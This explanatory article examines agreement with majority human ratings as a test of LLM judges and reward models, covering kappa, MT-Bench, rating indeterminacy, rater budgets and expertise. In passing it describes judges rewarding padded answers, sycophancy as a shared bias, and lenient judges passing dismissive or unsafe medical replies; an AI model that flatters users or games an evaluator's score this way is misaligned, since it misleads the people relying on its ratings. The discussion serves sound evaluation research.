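# Agreement with Majority Human Raters as an Alignment Benchmark, and Why It Is Questioned

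## How agreement with human raters became the test of AI judges

AI systems produce far more text than people can read, so developers and researchers use other models to do much of the checking. An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares the outputs of AI systems in place of a person. A reward model, which is used in training, learns from human comparisons to score outputs, and developers then train another model to raise that score. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and many chat assistants have been trained with some version of it.

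To test an AI judge, evaluators usually have a few people rate a sample of outputs, take the majority rating for each, and count how often the judge gives the same one. If agreement is high, the judge is used to rate thousands of outputs that no person will look at. Many also treat high agreement as a sign of alignment, reasoning that a judge that agrees with most people has learned what people value. Whether agreement shows that the judge has learned those values, that it is correct, or only that it is typical depends on assumptions that are easy to leave unstated.

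### From ratings to a majority label

A rater is a person who scores or compares AI outputs. The simplest method is to ask raters for a score. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters score each answer from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer contained made-up information. Their project, at OpenAI, produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The alternative is to show raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better, usually with the option of a tie.

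*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that each method has drawbacks for LLM judges. Single scores can miss small differences between answers, and they shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison is steadier, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so six systems make 15 pairs per question and twenty make 190. Ouyang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking raters to rank between four and nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

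Those comparisons are what a reward model learns from. Its training pushes up the score of the answer the rater preferred and pushes down the other, until the gap between two scores can serve as a prediction:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict a coin toss. A lead of one point predicts that the rater will choose A about 73% of the time.

Raters disagree, so evaluators often collect several ratings for each item (a single output or a pair of outputs) and reduce them to one. The majority label is the rating that most of the item's raters chose. Evaluators treat it as the correct answer, and many papers call it the gold label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) describes this as the usual procedure but argues that many items may have no gold label.

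Evaluators settle on a majority label in different ways. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AMA-Bench*, had at least two people label each item and brought in a third to settle disagreements. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, used five experts and took the median where no rating had a majority. Zheng and colleagues gave a judge half a point when the raters split evenly. The judge then rates the same items without seeing the human labels, and the evaluators count the matches. For a reward model, they count the pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred.

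### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters, or a judge and a label, give the same rating. Kappa corrects that share for agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

AMA-Bench gives a convenient example. It tests how well AI agents remember long records of their own actions, and an LLM judge decides whether each answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 300 answers:

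| | Human label: correct | Human label: incorrect | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: correct | 190 | 7 | 197 |
| Judge: incorrect | 15 | 88 | 103 |
| Total | 205 | 95 | 300 |

The judge and the label match on 190 + 88 = 278 items, so percent agreement is 278/300, or 92.7%. For kappa, suppose the judge had handed out its 197 "correct" verdicts at random. Both would say "correct" on 197/300 × 205/300 = 44.9% of items and "incorrect" on 103/300 × 95/300 = 10.9%, which makes 55.7% agreement by luck. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the judge actually covered:

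kappa = (0.927 − 0.557) / (1 − 0.557) ≈ 0.83

The correction matters most when one rating is much more common than the other. A judge that marked all 300 of these answers as correct without reading them would score 68.3% agreement but have a kappa of 0.

### InstructGPT and MT-Bench

The InstructGPT paper reported agreement between human raters mainly to describe its data. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (± 1.5 points). A second group, which had taken no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time (± 1.3 points). Ouyang and colleagues called these rates quite high for such a complex task, though two raters still disagreed on roughly one comparison in four. For comparison, they cited an earlier summarisation project in which researchers had agreed with each other 73% of the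 time.

Ouyang and colleagues also measured how often their reward models agreed with raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of raters in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. So a reward model matched a rater about as often as one rater matched another. They wrote that their method aligns a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

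MT-Bench, a year later, turned agreement into a pass mark for judges. It consists of 80 two-turn questions, from travel writing to algebra. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students. They then asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to compare the same answers. GPT-4 saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The result that people remember is that GPT-4 agreed with the raters more than the raters agreed with each other. The figures are these:

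| | GPT-4 and a rater | Two raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First turn, ties left out | 85% | 81% |
| Second turn, ties left out | 85% | 82% |
| First turn, ties counted | 66% | 63% |
| Second turn, ties counted | 66% | 67% |

The claim is right for the votes without ties, but when ties are counted, the lead disappears on the second turn. The four-point lead on the first turn is based on 859 votes for GPT-4 and 479 for the raters, so it is a little under two standard errors even if every vote is independent.

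In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues explain a deeper problem with the comparison. If three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement among them is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three raters, so it scores two thirds, even though it has shown no better judgement than the two people who also voted A. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by voting as most of them do.

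When Zheng and colleagues compared both GPT-4 and individual raters with the majority label, the order reversed. GPT-4 matched the label on 85% of non-tied items, while individual raters matched it on 90% in the first turn and 91% in the second. That comparison probably has the opposite bias, favoring the raters, because each rater's own vote seems to have counted toward the majority. A fair test would compare each rater with the majority of the other raters.

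Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, also served as a judge in the paper, and it matched the majority label on 86% of non-tied first-turn items, one percentage point above GPT-4. But Zheng and colleagues also took 23 answers that contained a list, padded each with a reworded copy of the same list, and asked the judges which version was better. Claude-v1 chose the padded version 91% of the time and GPT-4 9% of the time. Agreement on non-tied items did not reflect this difference, partly because leaving out ties also leaves out the items on which a judge changes its verdict when the answers switch order. With ties counted, agreement drops to 55% for Claude-v1 and 67% for GPT-4.

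Agreement also depends on which answers are compared, and almost any judge will score high on a test made up of pairs in which one answer is clearly better. GPT-4 agreed with raters about 70% of the time when the answers came from models of similar quality, and nearly always when one model was much better than the other.

### The same step in 2026

The practice has continued with newer models. Huang and colleagues built a benchmark in which models propose scientific laws from data, and tested GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and other models on it. LLM judges scored the proposals for scientific validity and for whether they recovered a hidden equation. Another judge checked whether a model had memorised the published formula. To validate each of the three kinds of verdict, five experts labelled 135 items without seeing the judge's answer or the name of the model. Against the experts' majority labels,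 kappa was 0.82 for validity, 0.84 for the hidden equation and 0.77 for memorisation. All three fell within the range of kappas between pairs of experts, though validity was at the bottom of its range of 0.82 to 0.91. Huang and colleagues call this comparison standard practice and cite the MT-Bench paper for it. Like the MT-Bench comparison, it favours the judge, because it compares the judge with a pooled label but the experts with one another individually.

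The 0.84 comes from a version of kappa for ordered scales, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. On that five-level scale, the judge gave the same score as the experts on only 66.7% of items but was within one level on 98.5%, so how closely it appears to match them depends heavily on which percentage is reported.

Some researchers compare the judge with individual raters instead of the majority vote, which removes the tilt. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a judge that looks for harmful social behaviour in chatbots, such as posing as a replacement for friends. On 90 replies, the judge agreed with individual raters 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). A second study broke the results down by type of behaviour and found a gap of the sort an average can hide. Two people agreed 90%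 of the time on whether a reply flattered the user, but the judge agreed with them only 70% of the time.

Medical researchers have adopted the method too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 13 studies that reported how often an LLM judge agreed with human experts. The rates ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

### Why use majority labels at all

There is a good case for the practice, most plainly its low cost. Zheng and colleagues paid raters $20 for twenty questions, and each of the 58 raters did at least that many, so the MT-Bench votes cost something over a thousand dollars. Because the votes are public, anyone can reuse them to test any number of judges. Sceptics can also recount them with or without ties and find the weak points described above. Most of the criticism of MT-Bench's headline result here relies on numbers that Zheng and colleagues published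 themselves.

Majority labels also reduce the developer's control over the test. A company that graded its judge against its own staff's idea of a good answer could change the standard whenever the judge failed. Votes from outsiders who do not know which model wrote each answer are harder to influence. The developer still has some discretion. OpenAI could not choose its raters' individual verdicts, but it wrote their instructions and selected them partly for their ability to spot harmful outputs.

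Human ratings also fit the purpose of alignment, because some of the qualities it aims for seem to depend on how people respond. One MT-Bench task is to write an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and it is hard to see what could make a post engaging other than readers finding it so. Tests of knowledge can miss such qualities. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the base model LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 and Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on chat conversations, scored 52.1. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 grading out of ten, they scored 2.61 and 6.39. People also much preferred Vicuna's answers, so asking them was the way to detect a large change that mattered to users.

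Finally, low agreement is informative even if high agreement is not. If nearly everyone thinks one answer is better and a judge keeps choosing the other, the first explanation to check is that the judge is broken.

### The argument in five premises

None of this yet shows that a judge with high agreement gives correct ratings. To get there one needs the idea of ground truth: the rating that is in fact correct, whether or not any rater gave it. One also needs a link from the vote to that truth, and from the vote to the judge. Written out, the argument has five premises:

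1. Each item has a right rating.
2. A typical rater gives the right rating more often than not.
3. Raters' mistakes are independent enough for a vote to remove them.
4. The closer a judge comes to the vote, the better the judge.
5. All this still holds for outputs beyond what the raters could produce or check.

If each item has a correct rating, and raters usually find it and make errors independently, the majority of a large enough group will almost always be correct. A bias that raters share, such as a preference for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy), can make the majority wrong no matter how many people vote. Even when most labels are right, ranking judges by agreement can fail, because a perfect judge loses points wherever the labels are wrong, and a worse judge that repeats the raters' mistakes can score higher.

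The last premise matters most as models improve. MT-Bench could largely avoid relying on it because its raters could skip up to five questions they felt unsure about and could see a reference solution for some of the mathematics and reasoning questions. There may be no reference solution for an output that goes beyond what anyone on the panel could work out.

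## Whether every item has one right rating

Whether an item has a right rating depends on what the rating is meant to measure, which evaluators often don't state. If a majority label represents what most people prefer, the vote determines the right rating. If it represents what a policy requires, the written rule determines the right rating, and a majority that misreads the rule is wrong. If it represents what is true, the vote is only evidence of the right rating.

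Tone is a matter of preference. Suppose a company asks its customers whether they like brisk or chatty replies, and 70% choose brisk. No further fact about what most customers prefer could overturn that result. The company can still go wrong by asking too few customers or by asking people who aren't customers, but those are problems with the sample.

Whether a drug dose is safe is a matter of fact, so a tenfold overdose is no safer if ten raters approve it. But a factual question can have more than one right rating. Several doses may be safe for the same patient, and if the question leaves out the patient's weight, there may be no way to choose between them.

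A proof is the clearest example of an item with one right rating, because one invalid step makes the proof fail however many raters approve it. Raters may disagree about whether a proof that skips a routine step deserves full marks, but that is a policy question that can be settled in the marking guide.

Toxicity is harder to place. A platform can make it a matter of policy by writing a rule against insults and threats, but such rules tend to use words like "disrespectful", which raters apply according to their own reactions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared prompts for LLM judges on toxicity and on sentiment (how positive or negative a text is). Human raters agreed with each other less about toxicity than about sentiment. The judges' agreement with the human ratings, on a chance-corrected scale like kappa's, ranged from 0.910 to 0.941 for toxicity, and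 more detailed instructions improved it. For sentiment, the instructions hardly mattered (0.963 to 0.964). These results fit the idea that some disagreement about toxicity is about the rule, though the judges may simply need more help with a harder task.

Many ratings mix all three. A rater comparing two replies about a drug dose may weigh whether the number is right, whether the assistant should have given one at all, and which reply sounds kinder. The vote records only which reply won. MT-Bench collected the same kind of vote for a blog post about Hawaii as for an algebra problem, so its single agreement rate combines questions that a vote can settle with others that it can't.

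### Indeterminate items and response sets

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when evaluators assume one right rating for indeterminate items, which are those with more than one reasonable rating. In the notes to their code, they trace the problem to missing context, vague definitions and fundamental disagreement between raters. "You people never learn" might be an ethnic insult or a joke between supporters of a losing football team, and a rater who sees only the sentence can reasonably read it either way.

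Rating forms usually require a forced choice, in which the rater must pick exactly one option, and this hides cases where more than one option seems reasonable. A form can instead ask for a response set, in which the rater ticks every option that seems reasonable. On a yes-or-no question, a rater can hold three views (only yes, only no, or either), but a forced choice allows only two answers.

Three of ten raters might label a comment "toxic" while the other seven label it "not toxic", which makes "not toxic" the majority label. But three of those seven might have found both answers reasonable and chosen "not toxic" only because they had to pick one. In that case, the raters' response sets, which include every answer each rater finds reasonable, would show that six accept "toxic" and seven accept "not toxic". The vote would be the same if all seven had been certain.

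An earlier draft of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, puts this into a formula:

observed votes = F × E × θ

Here θ is the share of raters who would hold each response set after careful thought. E gives the chance that a lapse of attention changes a rater's response set, and F gives the chance that a rater with a particular response set picks each option from it. An evaluator who uses forced choices sees only the product. In the example, θ is 30% "only toxic", 30% "either" and 40% "only not toxic". If nobody lapses and torn raters pick "toxic" with probability f, then

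share voting "toxic" = 0.3 + 0.3 × f

When f is 0 the share is 30%, and when f is 1 it is 60%. The majority label flips only because undecided raters fill in the form differently, even though no rater has changed their mind about the comment.

Collecting more votes doesn't solve this, since a larger panel only measures the same product more precisely. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even when raters make no errors, forced choices don't in general determine the response sets unless the form has an option for each possible response set. A yes-or-no form could include a "maybe" option, with instructions to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item on such a form was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on the ordinary form.

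An LLM judge also has to choose when both labels seem reasonable, and it may choose differently from people. Suppose a platform wants to suppress any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic. The comment above qualifies, since six of the ten raters accept "toxic" for it. A judge that picks "not toxic" in such cases matches the majority label but lets the comment through, whereas one that picks "toxic" suppresses it but loses a point for agreement. With enough borderline comments, the first judge has the higher agreement score but is worse for the platform to deploy.

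The draft's larger-scale simulations also showed that agreement with the majority label became an unreliable way to pick a judge when people and judges tended to break ties in opposite directions. Evaluators can't detect this difference in tie-breaking from forced choices alone.

### The Civil Comments experiment

In the draft, Guerdan and colleagues tested the idea on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They treated each comment as if an AI system had written it, and compared five judges: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral Small and Mistral Large. They measured how often each judge's decision to allow or suppress a comment matched the decision implied by the raters' response sets, with the cut-off at half of the raters.

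Nobody had asked the original raters for response sets. The data had three usable options: "very toxic", "toxic", and a merged group for "not toxic" and "hard to say". So Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of the raters in the merged group would also have accepted "toxic". In the ten-rater example that share is three in seven, or about 0.43. They tried values from 0 to 0.4, and the results depend heavily on which one is right:

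| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge with the best majority agreement | Judge chosen using response sets | Best of the five judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Each number is the share of comments the judge decided correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest majority agreement in every row because the raters' second answers aren't used in that score. The draft's headline figure, that the usual method can pick a judge that performs 34% worse, seems to come from the row for 0.3, where 0.55 is about 34% below 0.84.

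The result is reversed in the top three rows, which assume that few raters had a second answer in mind. There, majority agreement picks the best judge available, and the response-set measure picks a much worse one. A small change in this assumption can change the decision on a comment. For the comment with three votes in ten for "toxic", if 20% of the other seven raters would also accept "toxic", the total is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 44%, and the comment stays up. If 30% would, the total is 51%, and it comes down. The experiment therefore shows that majority agreement can pick the wrong judge, but not that it did so for the people who rated these comments.

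The published paper is broader than the draft, covering 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Its largest shortfall across the whole study is 31%, which is not a direct update of the draft's 34% for Civil Comments. In one example from Guerdan and colleagues, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, came fourth when they ranked judges by forced choices. They report that such reversals are common across tasks.

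An afternoon of rating could supply the missing number. By one estimate, about 100 ratings in which people give both a forced choice and a response set are enough to reconstruct the rest reasonably well, so it seems odd to argue at length about the assumption instead of replacing it with data.

The experiment also depends on a policy choice. Suppressing whatever half of raters could reasonably call toxic is a strict rule, and a platform might prefer to suppress only what most people would call toxic if they had to choose one answer. That platform would not need raters' second answers, and the ordinary majority label would be the right target.

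### Disagreement as information

Response sets show that one rater can hold two reasonable views. Different raters can also firmly hold different views, and a majority label discards those differences too. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that such disagreement often reveals something about the item, such as an ambiguous sentence, and that treating it all as noise discards that information. In 2022 Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues proposed training models to predict each rater's answer separately, so that the models learn how raters differ before any vote is taken.

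*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares two comments that have the same majority label but different splits among raters. All ten raters call the first comment "not toxic", while only six out of ten say so of the second. A judge that calls either comment toxic loses one point, even though four raters agree with it about the second comment and none agree with it about the first.

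The more serious objection is that majority labels erase minority views. Suppose one person in five finds a certain kind of joke demeaning. If an evaluator draws five raters at random for each joke, "demeaning" wins the vote about 6% of the time, and with fifteen raters it wins about 0.4% of the time. Adding raters gives a better estimate of what the majority thinks, but it also removes almost every trace of the 20% from the labels. A judge that had never learned that anyone minded these jokes would then score close to 100%.

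A system has to choose one action even when raters disagree. A filter either shows a comment or hides it, and a chatbot can't send the average of two replies. But the evaluator can still record how the raters split, so that each site can choose its own cut-off. A site for children can hide anything that 20% of raters find demeaning, and a forum for political argument can wait for 70%. A majority label fixes the cut-off at half before anyone has considered where it should be. An explicit cut-off may still overrule the minority, but someone has to decide that it should.

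Another reply is that some disagreement comes from inattention. People rating their two-hundredth comment of the day misread things and click the wrong button, and such mistakes don't support a theory of pluralism. Guerdan and colleagues included these lapses in their draft's simulations. Even when raters gave an unintended response set 30% of the time, this affected the choice of judge less than forced choices did. A lapse changes only the human side of the comparison, so it tends to lower every judge's score by a similar amount.

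That result depends on the convenient assumptions that all raters lapse at the same rate and that judges never lapse. Lapses also did more damage to estimates of how much toxic content there was, especially when the lapses favored one answer. So evaluators still need attention checks, and showing raters some items twice would help. A rater who changes their answer may have slipped the first time or may be torn. If two raters disagree and each repeats their own answer, the disagreement is probably real, and careful experts disagree in this way too.

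### More items or more raters

If the spread of opinion matters, evaluators have to budget for measuring it. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) asked how an evaluator should divide a fixed budget between items and raters. A budget of 1,000 ratings, for example, could cover 1,000 items with one rating each or 100 items with ten. The researchers, from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, say three to five raters per item is usual, and conclude that a reliable test often needs more than ten.

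This result comes from a simulation. For each imaginary item, the simulator drew the probability that a rater would choose each option, using patterns from real data on toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and tweets about jobs. It then drew ratings for the human panel and for two models. Model A used the same probabilities as the people, while model B had some random noise mixed in, so A was better by construction. The simulation measured how many ratings an evaluator would need to show that A was better at the usual statistical standard, meaning that a gap this large would appear by luck no more than 5% of the time if the models were equally good.

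The answer depends on how one scores the models. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation compares the whole spread. If people split 60/40 on an item and the model splits 90/10, the two differ by 0.3 on each option, for a total of 0.6. With model B's answers 30% noise, the cheapest successful budgets were these:

| Data behind the simulation | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
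| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 options | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 options | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

The finding that three to five raters per item are too few applies to tests of whether a model captures the range of human opinion. Evaluators usually validate judges by checking whether they match the majority label. For that purpose, using one or two raters per item and more items worked better than using three to five raters, except on the question with twelve options.

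This is surprising, since a label from one person is less reliable than a label from five. Pandita and colleagues explain that the models in their simulation also answer each item several times and take a vote. As the number of answers per item grows, voting reduces model B's noise and B catches up with model A. The number of items also shrinks, which makes the comparison less stable. In one run based on the toxicity data, with 2,500 ratings in total, model A scored higher on accuracy 86% of the time with one rater per item, 70% with five and 23% with 250. With 250 raters per item there were only ten items, so many of the comparisons were probably ties.

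With total variation, the better model in that run won 86% of the time with one rater per item, 78% with five, 77% with 25 and 87% with 250. Using five raters was clearly a poor choice, but using 250 was hardly better than using one.

Some of the recommended splits would also be strange in practice. A budget of 1,000 ratings at 120 per item covers about eight comments, and few people would trust a toxicity test that small, however well it measured opinion on each comment. So few items can work in the simulation because they all come from one simple distribution. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to check their results by collecting new ratings. Their simulator also can't distinguish a considered opinion from a careless click, because it draws both from the same probabilities.

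Some evidence from real ratings supports spending the budget on more items rather than on more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) resampled existing human ratings to see which study designs would rank systems in the same order if repeated. Rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

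One person's answer can still be a poor label for an item. A single rating per item can be enough to find the better of two models, even when many of the labels are wrong, because the errors average out over thousands of items. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those of the whole population of raters for 30% of items. They also found that going from one rating per item to three helped a great deal in choosing a judge, but that comparison did not reduce the number of items to offset the extra ratings.

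The budgets in *Forest vs Tree* may be too small, because its simulator draws each rating separately, as if from a new person. Real raters carry their habits from item to item, and some are stricter than others. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) added these habits to the simulation and found that reliable comparisons needed larger budgets and more raters. On the chatbot safety data, with the average size of the models' errors as the score, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. On the toxicity data it rose from 9 to 20. If the same five people rate a whole batch and three of them happen to be strict, the majority labels will tend to be strict throughout the batch, and adding more items for them to rate won't correct this.

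## How the raters' expertise changes the verdict

Raters differ in knowledge as well as strictness. The second premise behind majority labels is that a typical rater gives the right rating more often than not, and whether that is true depends on the raters' expertise, their training, and the time and reference material they have. Suppose they are checking a chatbot's answer about a drug dose. A pharmacist may notice at once that the dose is ten times too high, but not know whether the marking guide would pass a correct dose if the chatbot never asked about the patient's weight. Someone who has practised with the guide could get that part right without knowing any pharmacology. If neither of them has heard of the drug, the better rater is the one with a reference book and time to check it.

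"Expert" can mean that a rater knows the subject, has training in the rating scheme, or has the time and tools to check. Researchers usually use the word for people who know the subject, and compare them with lay raters, often crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online). But the experts may also get more training, time and pay, so a difference between the two groups doesn't by itself show that knowledge caused it.

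### Professional and crowd ratings of translations

Researchers in machine translation encountered this problem before LLM judges were common. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) collected new ratings of translations from the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly competition between translation systems. Crowdworkers and professional translators used the same scale, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), so the main difference between them was knowledge of translation. A separate group of professionals, trained in an error scheme, marked each mistake in a sentence and gave most major ones 5 points and most minor ones 1. A sentence with one badly mistranslated word and two clumsy phrases would score 7.

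These are some of the results for English to German, with each translation's rank out of ten:

| Translation | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, error points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best human translation | 5.31 (1st) | 5.16 (1st) | 0.75 (1st) |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) | 1.41 (3rd) |
| Best machine system | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) | 2.02 (4th) |
| Worst machine system | 4.85 (10th) | 3.32 (10th) | 2.99 (10th) |

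All three groups agreed on the best and worst translations. But the crowd gave the worst system 4.85 out of 6, only 0.46 points below the best human translation, while the professionals scored the two 1.84 points apart. The crowd also ranked the human paraphrase, in which linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could, below two machine systems. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easy to rate. For Chinese to English, the crowd ranked a machine system first and one of the two human translations seventh, while both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations highest. The crowd gave one rating per sentence and the professionals gave three, but each average covers more than 1,400 sentences, so careless clicks can't explain much of these differences.

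Training in the error scheme made less difference to the ranking. The two groups of professionals put the systems in nearly the same order. Their scores for single sentences correlated only moderately, though (about 0.5), perhaps partly because the groups contained different people. This weaker agreement is more worrying for anyone who wants labels and not just a ranking.

Researchers used the competition organisers' own human ratings to test automatic metrics, the forerunners of LLM judges. For Chinese to English, these ratings came from crowdworkers who compared each translation with a reference translation and did not use the Chinese original, so they had less information than the professionals as well as less expertise. When Freitag and colleagues tested the metrics against the professionals' error scores instead, the ranking of the metrics changed completely. Almost all of the metrics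 agreed with the professionals better than the competition's human ratings did, so a metric rejected for disagreeing with those ratings may have been a good one.

### Judging empathy

Expertise is less obviously necessary for judging empathy, since most people know what it is like to be comforted. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested this on 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help. The conversations came in equal numbers from four collections, each with its own framework, or set of rating questions. The paper calls the questions, 21 in all, sub-components. Some concern things visible in the text, such as whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more. Others require the rater to guess how a reply would make someone feel.

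The three experts, all co-authors of the paper, were two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Kumar and colleagues compared the experts' 3,150 ratings with 2,844 from crowdworkers and 3,150 from three LLMs, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the main results. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is designed for ordered scales. The median kappa across the 21 sub-components was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and the experts.

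The LLM's tiny lead over the experts means little, because the comparison favours the LLM just as the one in MT-Bench favoured GPT-4. The gap between the LLM and the crowd is much larger, but knowledge of empathy may not fully explain it. The LLM's prompt explained the framework and included three examples scored by experts, whereas most of the crowdworkers had little or no training in it.

One group of crowdworkers received up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings. Kumar and colleagues point out that these workers still fell short of the experts, even on whether a reply explored the other person's feelings (0.51, against 0.74 to 0.84 between experts). But their agreement with the experts averaged 0.53 across the framework they used, while the crowd averaged between 0.23 and 0.35 on the other three frameworks. The conversations and scales also differed, so the training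 may not explain the gap. Still, it seems too early to conclude that training lay raters doesn't help.

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 sub-components. At least 15 of those 18 measure good qualities, since only three of the 21 measure faults, such as dismissing someone's feelings. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed with the experts, one thought it validated the person's emotions, one took it as encouragement to say more, and one saw it as a sign of understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters give credit for good intentions.

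The LLM that matched the experts at 0.60 matched the crowd at a median of only 0.30, so an evaluator who had only the crowd's ratings would have thought it a poor judge. The easiest way to raise its score would have been to make it more generous. A judge that did well on this test would have learned roughly how supportive a reply sounds to an untrained person, and it might well pass a chatbot that brushes people off in a friendly tone. The evaluator couldn't detect this from the agreement score, because the crowd would have passed the chatbot too.

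The gap also appears outside empathy. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared LLMs, 165 American crowdworkers and the human coders from published research. The LLMs agreed more with the coders when the coders agreed more with each other, while the crowdworkers' agreement with the coders was consistently lower.

### Experts by their own account

Evaluators can try to fix this by selecting raters for expertise. On Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, this can mean relying on what people report about themselves. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people to classify the word "they" in Reddit comments as plural, generic (as in "any expert worth their salt") or referring to one specific person. Everyone read the same 250-word explanation, saw ten examples and could open the original thread, which was sometimes necessary.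 One commenter was upset at seeing "them" post on social media, and only an earlier comment about "an artist" shows that "them" meant one person.

With roughly equal training and tools, 41 crowdworkers who had declared skills in "English language" were right 68.5% of the time, and 25 who had not were right 69.0% of the time. Seven local students who had done well in linguistics classes were right 80.8% of the time, although nearly all of them spoke English as a second language. Hartmann suspects that the crowdworkers who ticked the "English language" box didn't take it to mean linguistics.

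The seven students did better than the crowdworkers, but with so few students the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.104), and two of them had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. The results are therefore weak evidence that real training in linguistics helps and claimed training doesn't. Hartmann also selected raters by performance, dropping those who did worse than chance on comments that needed the thread and keeping the better half of the rest. The 20 people left, 18 of them crowdworkers, averaged 78.5%. That figure is somewhat inflated because Hartmann chose them partly by their scores on the same test, but a trial task still looks like a better way to select raters than asking them whether they have training.

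The second premise held here on average, since every group chose the right one of three options well over half the time. Most people can still be wrong about particular comments. The instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants marked them as generic, apparently because they applied the general rule for statements about all members of a group. They lost marks for reasoning about grammar, so knowing the subject can conflict with following the scheme. Hartmann later decided to revise the scheme. The majority vote of the students and self-declared experts was right on 86.2% of comments and the best LLM on 94.5%, so the LLM must sometimes have been right when the vote was wrong.

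### Clinicians and LLM judges

In medicine, whether an LLM judge looks too lenient can depend on which doctor one asks. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut off the second half of the user's last message in a set of health conversations and had four AI models reply. A safe reply would notice that something was missing, or at least avoid a confident answer. Four LLM judges and two independent clinicians then marked 50 of the replies:

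| Rater | Replies marked as appropriate |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, who rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four approved. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician, and Grok was slightly stricter. The two clinicians agreed on 74% of replies, a kappa of 0.47. An evaluator who hired only the more lenient clinician would have concluded that most of the judges were about as strict as they should be.

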